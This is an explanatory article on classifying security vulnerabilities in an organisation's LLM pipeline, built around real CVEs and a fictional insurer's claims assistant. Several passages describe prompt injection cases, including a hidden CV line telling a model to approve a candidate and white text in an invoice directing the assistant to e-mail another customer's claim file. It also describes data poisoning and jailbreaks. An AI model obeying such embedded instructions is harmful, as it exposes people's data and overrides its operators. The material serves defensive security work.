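# Building a taxonomy of vulnerabilities for LLM pipelines in an organisation

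## What a vulnerability taxonomy is, and the parts of an LLM pipeline

A vulnerability taxonomy is a set of categories for the security flaws in an organisation's systems, with stated rules for deciding where each flaw belongs. The best-known public scheme for ordinary software is twenty years old. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants, write text by predicting it one fragment at a time. They make this sorting harder because a company that uses one also takes on training data, model files, supporting software and connections to its own records, and an attacker can start from any of these. These are all parts of the LLM pipeline, which is everything the company uses to train, store and serve the model, connect it to data and tools, and let people use it.

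The terms need to be defined before the categories, because official sources disagree about them. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, quotes a definition of a vulnerability as "a weakness in the computational logic" of software or hardware. NIST's *weakness*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives several meanings for "weakness", from a defect that may lead to undesirable behaviour to poor coding practice. If one tester in a company uses "vulnerability" for a hole in a particular server and a colleague uses it for a general kind of mistake, the company can't combine their counts.

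### Six terms and one case

In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Langflow, an open-source drag-and-drop program for building workflows around AI models. The flaw let an outsider run code on a Langflow server without logging in, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*.

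A **vulnerability** is a flaw in a particular system that an attacker can exploit. This one exists only in Langflow versions before 1.9.0.

A **weakness** is a type of flaw, and a vulnerability is an instance of that type in a particular system. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the main public list of weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, links the Langflow vulnerability to three weaknesses: code injection, a narrower variety called eval injection, and missing authentication for a critical function. Many other programs share these weaknesses. Since one vulnerability can match several types, it may not be possible to put every finding in exactly one category.

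A **threat** is a possible event in which someone or something exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. For example, an attacker might scan the internet for Langflow servers, break into one and copy the passwords stored there. The threat depends on the company as well as the flaw. A server that only three engineers can reach has the same vulnerability as one open to the internet, but the threat to it is much smaller.

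A system's **attack surface** is all the points where an attacker can put data in, take data out or influence what the system does. For a Langflow server, these include the web page, the programming interface behind it, and any outside document that a workflow reads. The flaw is at one of these points, and GCVE describes it as a way to build public flows without authentication.

A **trust boundary** is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. An anonymous request crosses one when it reaches the part of the server that executes code, and Langflow failed to check the request there. MITRE's related term, "control sphere", means the resources and actions available to one actor, or to a group under the same restrictions. Vulnerabilities can arise when a product fails to enforce the boundary of a sphere or defines the sphere too broadly.

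An **incident** is an event in which someone exploited a vulnerability or otherwise breached a system's security. Techzine reports that attackers first exploited the Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. A severe vulnerability does not always lead to an incident. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let an attacker extract internal documents and chat histories. It had the same severity score as the Langflow flaw, 9.3 out of 10, but according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

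### Registers, ranked lists and taxonomies

A register gives each flaw its own number. The public register is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which is where the Langflow flaw's label, CVE-2026-33017, comes from. CVE dates from 1999, and MITRE runs it with US government money, which nearly ran out in April 2025, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines each number as referring to one specific vulnerability, so that a supplier, a customer and a researcher can be sure they mean the same flaw. More than 530 organisations are allowed to issue numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). One of them is OpenAI, which numbers the flaws that outsiders report in its products (OpenAI, 2025).

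The CVE register is growing fast. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries for the year by 18 September, partly because AI models now find flaws themselves. The register still leaves much of a company's own pipeline uncovered, because a CVE number belongs to a publicly known flaw in a specific product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. A wrongly set permission on a company's private document store will almost never get one.

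The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, covers the types. Its entries range from abstract to specific. A "class", such as uncontrolled resource consumption, applies to any technology. A "base" weakness, such as path traversal (an externally supplied file name makes the program reach outside the folder it should stay in), is detailed enough to suggest a method of detection. A "variant" usually concerns one language or technology. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026, holds 956 weaknesses. It also renamed "categories", CWE's term for bundles of entries with something in common, to "groupings", because users kept confusing "category" with "class".

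Few of these weaknesses are specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026) lists the 17 that matter most for AI products. Four are specific to AI, and the other thirteen, including path traversal, occur in all kinds of software. An organisation building a taxonomy for its LLM pipeline can therefore borrow a good deal from existing taxonomies.

A ranked list such as MITRE's yearly Top 25 helps a company decide what to teach its developers or repair first. It orders weaknesses by how common they are and how severe they are on average. MITRE also published the fifteen weaknesses that narrowly missed the 2025 list, and a tester who finds one of them has nowhere to put it in the Top 25. A taxonomy, by contrast, must have a place for every finding within its scope, including rare ones, and a rule that leads two people to the same place. CWE comes close to this, but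 some of its weaknesses overlap, and version 5.0 introduced a formal way to record those overlaps.

### Data, models, frameworks and interfaces

*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of flaws in the software around LLMs, sorts 529 vulnerabilities from 75 projects into a data layer, a model layer and an application layer. A company's own inventory benefits from a fourth group, made by splitting the application layer into the software libraries that connect the system's parts and the user interface, because these tend to have different owners and different flaws.

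*Data* covers everything the model learns from or reads. Some of it is for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that it takes on a particular task or style. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect remains after the examples are gone. Other data is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches stored documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Usually the software has already converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Data also includes the files that users upload.

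*Models* are parameter files that a company holds or uses through a supplier. The company can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and run it on its own machines. It can also fine-tune an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that changes the larger model's behaviour. If it instead sends requests to a model that a supplier hosts, it never holds the parameter file and cannot inspect it.

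*Frameworks* are the software libraries and platforms that developers use to train, serve and connect models. Serving software loads a model and answers requests to it. An orchestration library such as LangChain links the steps by fetching documents, assembling the model's input and passing on the output. Experiment-tracking software records training runs and often stores the resulting models.

*Interfaces* are the points where users, other programs or tools exchange data with the pipeline: chat windows, programming interfaces (APIs) and tool connections. Tool connections turn a model into an agent, meaning a model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. The model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result as further text, which the model uses to decide its next step.

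Wang and colleagues found 266 of their vulnerabilities in the application layer, 226 in the model layer and 37 in the data layer. The minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the register, record a similar judgement from an AI working group that most issues arise in applications of models and few in the models themselves. Both observations concern reported software flaws. Doctored training examples in one company's storage are not a software flaw and would not be counted, so the count of 37 is weak evidence of how safe the data are.

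### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software security relies on keeping instructions separate from data. David C illustrates this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a command in SQL, the language of databases, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the input to the database separately. The database then treats the input only as something to store or look up, whatever it contains, so the attack always fails.

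No such fix exists for an LLM. The model receives the developer's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. Nothing in this process forces the model to obey one part of the sequence and treat another only as data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

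The applicant's trick is a prompt injection, which is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is "indirect" when, as here, the attacker never uses the system directly but writes something that the system will later read. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions or by marking which passages are data. David C doubts that these measures will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. He advises companies to limit what a model can do once an attack has succeeded. This matters most for agents, because their output triggers actions in other software.

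MITRE gives less weight to the missing separation. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, so it matters little whether the behaviour comes from code, configuration or data. In its entry for prompt injection, the weakness is that the product builds prompts in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE acknowledges there that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. Its wording is still the more useful one for a company's taxonomy, because it identifies something the company's own developers built and can change, while the term "prompt injection" alone names an attack.

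Data poisoning is tampering with data that a model learns from or retrieves, in order to change its behaviour. Poisoned fine-tuning examples change the model's parameters, and deleting the examples afterwards does not undo the change. A poisoned document in a RAG store affects the model's behaviour only until it is removed. If that document contains instructions to the model, the attack is both data poisoning and prompt injection, so a taxonomy needs a rule for how to classify it.

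### An insurer's claims assistant

A fictional insurance company has an assistant, made up of twelve components, that helps customers and staff with claims. A customer whose car has been in a collision opens the web chat, uploads photographs and a repair invoice, and asks whether the policy will pay. The orchestration library searches the policy documents for relevant passages and sends them, with the question and the invoice, to the company's own model. The model retrieves the claim's status through the tool connection, writes an answer and triggers a confirmation e-mail to the customer. When the company's servers are overloaded, a supplier's hosted model takes over.

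| Group | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past claims | Examples for fine-tuning |
| Data | Index of policy documents | Supplies passages for RAG |
| Data | Customer uploads | Photographs, invoices and letters that the model reads |
| Models | Downloaded open-weight model | Produces the answers |
| Models | Fine-tuned adapter | Fits that model to the insurer's claims work |
| Models | Hosted fallback model | Answers when the insurer's own model cannot |
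| Frameworks | Experiment-tracking software | Records fine-tuning runs and stores their results |
| Frameworks | Serving software | Runs the open-weight model and its adapter |
| Frameworks | Orchestration library | Assembles the input and passes on the output |
| Interfaces | Web chat | Connects customers |
| Interfaces | Staff API | Connects the claims handlers' own programs |
| Interfaces | Tool connection | Looks up claims and sends e-mail |

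The repair invoice comes from a garage the insurer knows nothing about. The pipeline puts it in the same token sequence as the insurer's instructions and passes that sequence to a model that can send e-mail.

First, a taxonomy helps the insurer find gaps. Suppose its testers have examined the web chat and the staff API every year. When the security team sorts their reports by the twelve components, the row for the experiment-tracking software is empty, and the team can ask whether the testers found nothing there or never looked.

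A taxonomy also helps different people record the same kind of finding in the same way, which does not always happen in public records. In February 2025 GitLab, a platform for software developers, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker read a private discussion by prompt injection. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists it under that weakness number, which covers prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, files the Copilot flaw, published four months later, under the older and broader heading of command injection. Field Effect reports that the discoverers of the Copilot flaw coined their own class for it, "LLM Scope Violation". Anyone who searches by one of these labels will miss flaws filed under the others.

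Categories also help the insurer assign work. A flaw in the serving software goes to the engineers who run the servers, and a doctored record among the past claims goes to whoever looks after the claims data. The insurer can also compare this year's findings with last year's, or the claims assistant with the next LLM system it builds, but only if the categories keep the same meaning and the testers look equally hard each time.

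## Choosing what to classify and how to divide it

Suppose a customer of the fictional insurer uploads a repair invoice with a line of white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to look up another customer's claim and e-mail the file to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and the tool connection sends the e-mail. Three testers write this up. One records a prompt injection, another a leak of personal data, and the third a fault in the tool connection. All three are right, but the insurer now has three records of one event because it never decided what kind of thing it was classifying.

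### Weaknesses, attacks, harms or components

The testers' labels mix different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is an attack, a leak of personal data is a harm, and the tool connection is a component. None of the labels describes a weakness. One weakness here is that the tool connection fetches any claim the model requests without checking whether it belongs to the customer in the conversation.

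A list that mixes these kinds leads to double counting. The invoice is counted under prompt injection, data leaks and the tool connection, so a single event adds three to the year's total. If next year's testers write shorter reports, the total falls even though the assistant is no safer. People will also argue about which row the invoice belongs in, and no evidence can settle this because it belongs in all three.

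Published lists have the same problem. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 vulnerabilities. They include prompt injection, which is an attack, and "API security risks", which describes where attacks arrive. Malicious text sent to a public API fits both categories, and the survey covers prompt injection under each.

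The confusion is older than LLMs. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) sorted fifty real flaws and counted viruses among them. A later paper, *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, repeats an objection by a researcher named Howard that if a system has a virus, the flaw is a defect in the system, not the virus itself. Likewise, the invoice is not the flaw, because the insurer can delete it and the next one with a hidden line will work just as well.

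The insurer should make weaknesses its main entries, because its own staff can repair them and the list doesn't have to grow each time an attacker finds a new way to hide a sentence. The same record should also have separate fields for the attack, the component and the harm. Testers can use the attack to decide what to try again after the repair, managers can see from the harm why it matters, and the component suggests who should make the repair. The drawback is that testers usually see the attack and the harm first, so the weakness field needs to allow "not yet known" until someone has investigated.

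### What makes a taxonomy sound

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory classified each flaw by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appears. They separate intentional flaws from accidental ones, and divide the accidental ones into six types, such as failing to check input. They divide the time of entry into development, maintenance and operation. They divide location into hardware and software, and software into the operating system, support programs and applications. MITRE lists their paper among the sources for CWE.

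Landwehr and colleagues chose their questions because different answers call for different decisions. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should help. If people plant most of them deliberately, hiring more trustworthy programmers may work better. They say that a taxonomy embodies a theory of the things it sorts, because it determines which facts people record and which differences count. In their collection, 38 of the 50 flaws arose during development, though they warn that the sample is not representative.

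The missing check in the insurer's tool connection fits this scheme well. It is an accidental flaw, introduced during development, in an application. Its type is "inadequate identification/authentication", which covers programs that carry out a protected operation without sufficiently checking who is asking and with what authority. The other flaw, that the model follows the hidden line, is harder to classify. The nearest type is a validation error, in which a program fails to check that its input conforms to its assumptions. But that type suggests that a better check would solve the problem, and no known check reliably prevents prompt injection.

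Landwehr and colleagues wanted categories that don't overlap and that together cover everything. They achieved this for the broad divisions, but often couldn't at finer levels. Two of the fifty flaws appear in two places under "how". They also acknowledged that authentication flaws could count as validation errors, but kept them separate because there were so many. A written rule helps where a boundary is unclear. For example, they assigned a flaw to the specification if the programmer had correctly implemented a bad specification, and to the code if nobody could confirm that the code matched the specification.

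Bishop and Bailey (1996) wanted a stricter taxonomy that gives each vulnerability a single place, as the classification of animals does for each species. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, they showed that two example security flaws could each go in several places under all three of the earlier schemes they examined.

This happens partly because people describe a flaw at different levels. At the level of the whole claims assistant, the flaw is that one customer can obtain another's file. In the tool connection, it is a missing check. In the software that assembles the model's input, it is that text from a stranger's invoice sits next to the insurer's instructions. Each description is accurate, so the insurer's rules have to say which level to use. A workable rule is to describe the flaw in the component where a change would remove it. In the invoice case, more than one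 component fits this rule, which suggests the event involved more than one flaw.

In a 1998 report that proposed a common language for security incidents, Howard and Longstaff wrote that categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, repeatable and useful, among other things. Mutually exclusive categories don't overlap, and exhaustive categories cover every finding. Categories are repeatable if different people, or the same person at different times, would put a finding in the same one, and useful if they help people do their work.

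These aims can conflict. Adding an "other" category makes any taxonomy exhaustive, but readers learn very little from a finding filed there. Landwehr and colleagues put four of their fifty flaws in a category for remaining logic errors, which seems tolerable. If a third of the insurer's findings ended up in "other", the categories would need work. Very broad categories make it easier for two people to agree, but they also group flaws that need different repairs. A company should usually give up some precision for repeatability, because comparisons between years depend on consistent classification.

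### Building the categories in rounds

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, researchers in information systems, published a general procedure for developing taxonomies in 2013. The builder first uses the taxonomy's purpose to choose one property, which they call the meta-characteristic, from which all the categories should follow. For the insurer, it could be "what someone would have to change to remove the flaw". The builder also decides in advance when to stop.

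The builder then works in rounds. Each round starts either from cases, by grouping real findings according to what they have in common, or from ideas, by proposing categories from existing knowledge and then checking whether real findings fit them. After each round, the builder compares the result with the stopping conditions and starts another round if any are not met.

Some of the conditions are matters of fact: the builder has examined all the cases or a representative sample, the last round did not add, merge or split any categories, every category contains at least one case, and no category appears twice. Others require judging whether the taxonomy is concise but still separates the cases well enough, covers the field, allows for additions, and explains something about the things it sorts.

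In an invented example, the insurer's security team first sorts 30 old findings into eleven groups. Two of the groups differ only in whether the hidden text came in a PDF or a photograph, so the team merges them, leaving ten. In the second round, the team goes through the pipeline's twelve components and asks what could be wrong with each. It has no category for experiment-tracking software that exposes its records to the whole company, so it adds one. In the third round, it sorts the 30 findings again, together with ten published cases from other companies, and doesn't need to change the categories, so it can stop.

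If the insurer used only its own findings and no published cases, it would have to delete the new category, because every category must contain a case and its testers have never looked at the experiment-tracking software. The taxonomy would then hide the gap it was supposed to reveal. A published case from another company is enough to justify the category, even if the insurer's own count for it stays at zero.

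Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, used a similar process on 85 papers about agent security. They fixed four broad layers first, then derived the types within each layer from the papers, merging 23 candidate types into 13 over three rounds. To check repeatability, a second reviewer independently classified 15 of the papers and agreed with the first on 94% of the vulnerability labels. The agreement is encouraging, but 15 papers is a small sample for 13 types, and some types may have appeared in it once or not at all.

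### How three surveys divide the field

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages. The first four cover how the model is made: data collection, pretraining (initial training on a very large body of text), post-training alignment (further training that shapes how the model follows instructions and when it refuses), and packaging and supply chain. The other four cover how it is used: retrieval and memory, prompting and inference (running the model to produce an answer), tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance.

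They argue that an attack's name is too vague without the pipeline stage, because the same name can refer to attacks on different things. "Poisoning" can mean tampering with pretraining data, a document store or a tool's description. The repairs differ too. The insurer can replace a doctored policy document, but if someone doctors its fine-tuning examples, it has to retrain the adapter.

This scheme's weakness is that only some of the stages follow one another in time. Retrieval, prompting and tool use are parts of a running application, and a single customer question can pass through all of them within seconds. It is therefore often unclear at which stage an attack on the live assistant happened, although a flaw in pretraining data is easy to place.

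De Maio and colleagues use only three phases: training, inference and deployment. The boundary between inference and deployment is unclear. They write that users begin to interact with the model in the inference phase "once deployed", but define deployment as the integration of the model into real applications. Every attack on the insurer's live assistant would therefore fall in both phases, which is probably why prompt injection appears under both in their survey.

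Hossain and colleagues divide agents into four layers by function. The perception layer takes in and interprets input, the "brain" layer reasons and plans, the action layer calls tools and runs code, and the interaction layer communicates with other agents, memory stores and outside services. They avoid organising by attack name because researchers use the names inconsistently. A company can give each layer's list of vulnerabilities to the people who build that part of the system, which is an advantage over the lifecycle schemes.

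| Survey | Principle of division | Top-level groups | Where hidden instructions in a document go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanzi and Tang | Lifecycle stage and part of the application | 8 | Retrieval and memory, if the software retrieves the document |
| De Maio and colleagues | Lifecycle phase | 3 | Inference, and again under deployment |
| Hossain and colleagues | Function within the agent | 4 | Perception |

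Hossain and colleagues claim that their layers are mutually exclusive "with regard to primary function", meaning that each component belongs only to the layer that matches its main job. They also acknowledge that several attacks spread across layers as they run. The two statements are compatible because an attack can affect components in several layers even if each component belongs to only one. However, a company needs to classify vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability can belong to more than one layer.

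Hossain and colleagues put some attacks in more than one layer of their taxonomy. The clearest example is a web page that contains malicious instructions for an agent, which appears in the perception layer as an example of indirect prompt injection and in the interaction layer as "webpage poisoning". Memory poisoning is in the brain layer in their tables but in the interaction layer in their text. Poisoning of a RAG store is in the interaction layer in one table and the brain layer in another. They announce 13 types, but one table lists 15 and another 14. A final check for duplicates, as in the stopping conditions of Nickerson and colleagues, would have caught most of these problems.

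An employee who finds a doctored policy document would therefore have two layers to choose from and no rule for choosing. The four layers are still a reasonable starting point if the insurer adds such a rule, such as assigning each finding to the layer whose component needs repair.

All three schemes come from published research, which covers some areas much better than others. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers and found that 56 deal with the perception layer and four with the action layer. They attribute this to convenience, since anyone with access to a model can test prompts, while testing a code-running agent requires a full working environment. De Maio and colleagues likewise found 39 papers on inference and only ten on deployment. A taxonomy that takes its categories from papers will be detailed where research is easy. The insurer should not conclude from a survey's few entries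 on tool connections that its own connection needs less attention.

### One event in four placements

The invoice with the hidden line can fall into a different category under each principle of division, and each category leads to a different team. The teams below, like the insurer, are fictional.

| Question | Placement | Team it points to |
|---|---|---|
| At which stage did the attack succeed? | Prompting and inference | Developers who assemble the model's input |
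| In which layer did it begin? | Perception | Team that runs the web chat and its uploads |
| Which weakness let the file out? | No check that the claim belongs to this customer | Developers of the tool connection |
| What harm followed? | Disclosure of personal data | Privacy office |

Choosing the stage already takes judgement. Natanzi and Tang list direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model, under prompting, and indirect injection under retrieval and memory. The invoice was uploaded, so the software never retrieved it from a store. The injection looks direct if the customer wrote the hidden line, but it is indirect if the garage wrote it without the customer's knowledge. The same file with the same effect could therefore go under either stage depending on who wrote the line, which the insurer may never find out.

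If the insurer recorded only the harm, the case would go to the privacy office, which could inform the customer whose file leaked but couldn't repair the assistant. If the insurer recorded only the layer, the web chat team might add a filter for white text, and the next attacker could hide the instruction in a photograph. Recording the weakness, which is that the tool connection doesn't check whose claim it is fetching, leads to a better repair. With that check in place, the model could still follow a hidden instruction but could no longer obtain a stranger's file.

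Even that repair is incomplete. Suppose the garage wrote the line and asked for the file of the customer who uploaded the invoice. The check would pass because the claim belongs to that customer, but the file would still go to the garage. The tool connection therefore has another flaw, which is that it sends claim files to any address the model supplies. Both flaws can be exploited because the pipeline mixes untrusted text with instructions, a third weakness that the insurer can reduce but not eliminate. It is best to record this event as three linked vulnerabilities, each with its own weakness and repair.

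### One tree or several labels

In a single tree, each finding has exactly one place. This makes counting easy, because the branch totals add up to the number of findings. A new tester has only one decision to make, and each finding has one obvious owner. If the branches follow components, the insurer can hand each branch to the team responsible.

A tree has to divide vulnerabilities by one attribute first. If it branches by component and then by weakness, the pipeline's missing permission checks are scattered across twelve branches, and nobody sees that the developers keep making the same mistake. If it branches by weakness first, the team that runs the tool connection has to search every branch to find the vulnerabilities it needs to fix.

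Using several independent labels avoids this. Natanzi and Tang record five things about each attack: its stage, the security objective it violates, what the attacker can do, the mechanism, and the layer of defence that applies. These fields have 8, 8, 10, 12 and 11 possible values, so a tester has to learn 49 in total. A tree with a separate branch for every combination would need 8 × 8 × 10 × 12 × 11 = 84,480 endpoints, nearly all of them empty.

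Natanzi and Tang also do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive, because real attacks combine techniques. In their example, an attacker puts a prompt injection in a poisoned document, hides it with unusual characters, makes the model reveal its hidden instructions and triggers a tool that has too many privileges. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They give each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide the combination of techniques.

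Bishop's later paper *Vulnerabilities Analysis* (1999) broke each vulnerability down into "primitive conditions" that must all hold for it to exist. Preventing one of those conditions could then prevent vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet. *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (2006), which Bishop wrote with Engle, Whalen and others, arranged such conditions in a tree but let one vulnerability belong to several classes. The insurer's leak fits this model well. For it to happen, the model had to read the hidden line, and the tool connection had to fetch a stranger's claim and send the file to an unknown address. Preventing any one of these steps would have stopped the leak.

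Labels also have drawbacks. Each additional field is another chance for two people to disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that two testers agree 94% of the time on each of five fields, and that their disagreements are independent. They would fill in all five identically only 73% of the time (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73). Five fields also take longer to complete than one, and busy testers will leave some blank.

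Totals become harder to interpret too. The action layer makes up under 5% of the papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed. They also count every occurrence of each type, so one paper can contribute many times, and by that count the four action-layer types account for 82 of 303 occurrences, or 27%. Tool manipulation alone has 54, more than any other type. A manager might conclude that the action layer gets little attention or a lot, depending on which figure they saw.

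For a company the size of the insurer, a mixture works best. Each vulnerability gets exactly one weakness, from a small tree, and one component, but it can have as many attack and harm labels as apply. Reports count vulnerabilities, not labels. This gives the insurer totals it can trust and an owner for each repair, and it can still search for everything that involves prompt injection. The insurer should add other fields, such as the attacker's goal that NIST uses in its scheme, only when someone can name a decision that depends on them.

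### False and harmful output

An LLM can cause harm even when no one attacks it. The claims assistant might wrongly tell a customer that the policy covers flood damage, or write a rude reply. People disagree about whether such failures belong in a security taxonomy. At least one company catalogue, from the network equipment maker Cisco, covers both safety and security in a single scheme.

The 17 vulnerabilities listed by De Maio and colleagues include hallucination (confident output that is false or made up), bias and toxicity, and misuse, in which someone uses a working model for a harmful purpose such as writing fraudulent e-mails. Their best argument for including these is that attackers can cause some of them. They cite experiments in which malicious changes to retrieved documents reliably led a model to produce false answers. But they also say that biased or toxic output often stems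 from the model's training data or design, without any hostile input, and that misuse does not aim to compromise the model. Their definition of a vulnerability requires that someone can exploit the flaw, and not every entry on their list clearly meets it.

Natanzi and Tang go further and define a vulnerability as something an attacker can exploit or that people can trigger by accident. They add five objectives, including safety and fairness, to the traditional security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This suits a survey of everything that can go wrong with an LLM, but a company that used it would send a complaint about a wrong answer and a report of a break-in to the same queue, although different people have to deal with them.

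Landwehr and colleagues offer a more practical test. They define a security flaw as a part of a program that can cause the system to violate its security requirements, which depend on the system. They write that letting users install their own programs is a flaw in an air traffic control system, but that forbidding it on a personal computer would be absurd. The insurer can use the same test if it writes down its requirements, for example that no outsider can change what the assistant says about cover.

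Under that requirement, the false answer about flood damage is a vulnerability if a doctored document caused it and a quality defect if the model simply got it wrong. The requirement does not address rude replies, so the insurer has to decide separately whether a customer who provokes one has found a security flaw.

Limiting the taxonomy to problems that involve an attacker risks leaving other defects unrecorded. An insurer may lose more money by wrongly promising cover to a thousand customers than by leaking one file, so it should keep quality defects in a separate register that uses the same component names. Testers usually don't know the cause of a false answer when they first see it, and shared names make it easy to move the record between registers once someone has found out whether an attacker was involved.

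## Listing the components and trust boundaries of the pipeline

A taxonomy can reveal gaps only among the components the insurer has listed, so the insurer needs an inventory before it writes any taxonomy entries. It has to find every LLM system in use, list the parts of each, diagram how data moves between them, mark the trust boundaries, and record who can write to each input and what each output can reach.

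### Finding the systems and their parts

Some of the systems will be unapproved. An employee can start using a hosted model within minutes, with a private account or a company credit card, and the security team may never hear of it. To find such use, the team can check network logs for connections to model suppliers, expense claims for subscriptions, and source code for suppliers' libraries and API keys. The company's sign-in system also lists the outside applications that employees have allowed to read their mail or files. None of these records will show that someone photographed a letter and gave it to a chatbot on their own phone, so the team also has to ask people, who will answer more honestly if they expect help rather than punishment. Approved software needs checking too, because a supplier can add an LLM feature in an ordinary update.

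Suppose the insurer's search turns up a script that one claims handler uses to send customers' letters to a hosted model for summaries. The script is a separate system and gets its own inventory, but it processes the same letters as the claims assistant, so a letter with hidden instructions could affect both.

For each system, the team lists the datasets, model files, libraries, outside services, credentials and tools, with a version and an owner for each. The team uses the version to check whether a published flaw, such as the one in Langflow, affects the insurer. A hash, which is a short value computed from a file's contents, can serve as the version of a dataset or model file because it changes whenever the file does. For a hosted model, the team can record only the name and version that the supplier reports. For a credential, the team should record what it gives access to and which programs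 use it, but never the secret itself.

### AI bills of materials

Part of this list can be machine-readable. A software bill of materials is a file that lists the libraries in a product and their versions, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. When someone publishes a flaw in a library, a program can search all the company's bills for that library and version and find the affected systems at once.

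Two common formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later gained fields for AI. In CycloneDX, a model's entry can include a model card, which describes the model's task, design, training data and known limits. SPDX has one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets.

A bill of materials is mainly a list of parts, and many of the insurer's problems lie in how it has connected them. The bill would name the library behind the tool connection, but it wouldn't show that the connection fetches any customer's claim on request. CycloneDX has a field for whether the use of a service crosses a trust boundary, but somebody has to work out the answer first. If the developers generate the bill only at each release, it also goes out of date in between, because the insurer's staff may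 add a policy document every week. And if the supplier of the fallback model doesn't disclose its training data, that part of the bill stays blank.

### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows users and outside systems, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes the usual way to draw one. The analyst first draws the whole system as a single box surrounded by its users and third parties, then draws the processes and data stores inside the box. The paper notes that breaking the system down once in this way often gives enough detail.

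In the insurer's diagram, arrows run from the web chat through the orchestration library and the serving software to the model. From the model, one arrow leads back to the customer and another to the tool connection, which leads to the claims records and the e-mail system. A separate arrow connects the orchestration library to the supplier of the fallback model.

The team then marks the trust boundaries. Two are easy to see, one between the customer and the web chat and one between the insurer and the supplier. A third, between the model and the tool connection, would not appear on a network diagram because both run on the insurer's own servers. It is still a trust boundary because the model may follow instructions from whoever wrote the invoice.

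For the same reason, the record of who can write to an input should name the people who wrote the text as well as the account that delivered it. The table shows part of the fictional insurer's record.

| Component | Who can write to it | What its output can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Claims handlers, and customers through the claims they submit | The next version of the adapter |
| Index of policy documents | The product team | The model's input in any conversation |
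| Customer uploads | Customers, and anyone whose documents they pass on | The model's input in that conversation |
| Experiment-tracking software | All engineers | The adapter that the serving software loads |
| Tool connection | The model | Any claim record and any e-mail address |

### STRIDE, component by component

With the diagram finished, the team can ask what might go wrong at each part of it. This is threat modelling, and the best-known checklist for it is Microsoft's STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. Spoofing means impersonating a user or program, tampering means changing data without permission, and repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove it. The other three are information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining access normally reserved for others).

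Not every threat applies to every part of the diagram, so STRIDE links the two:

| Part of the diagram | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| User or outside system | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | All six |

The insurer would consider two threats for the customer, three for the index of policy documents and six for the tool connection. For each pair of element and threat, the analyst goes through a tree of more specific threats, discards those that the system's stated assumptions rule out, and writes down the rest. In the main part of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, diagrams with an average of 14 elements produced an average of 214 applicable threats. Analysts usually shorten the work by treating similar elements as one.

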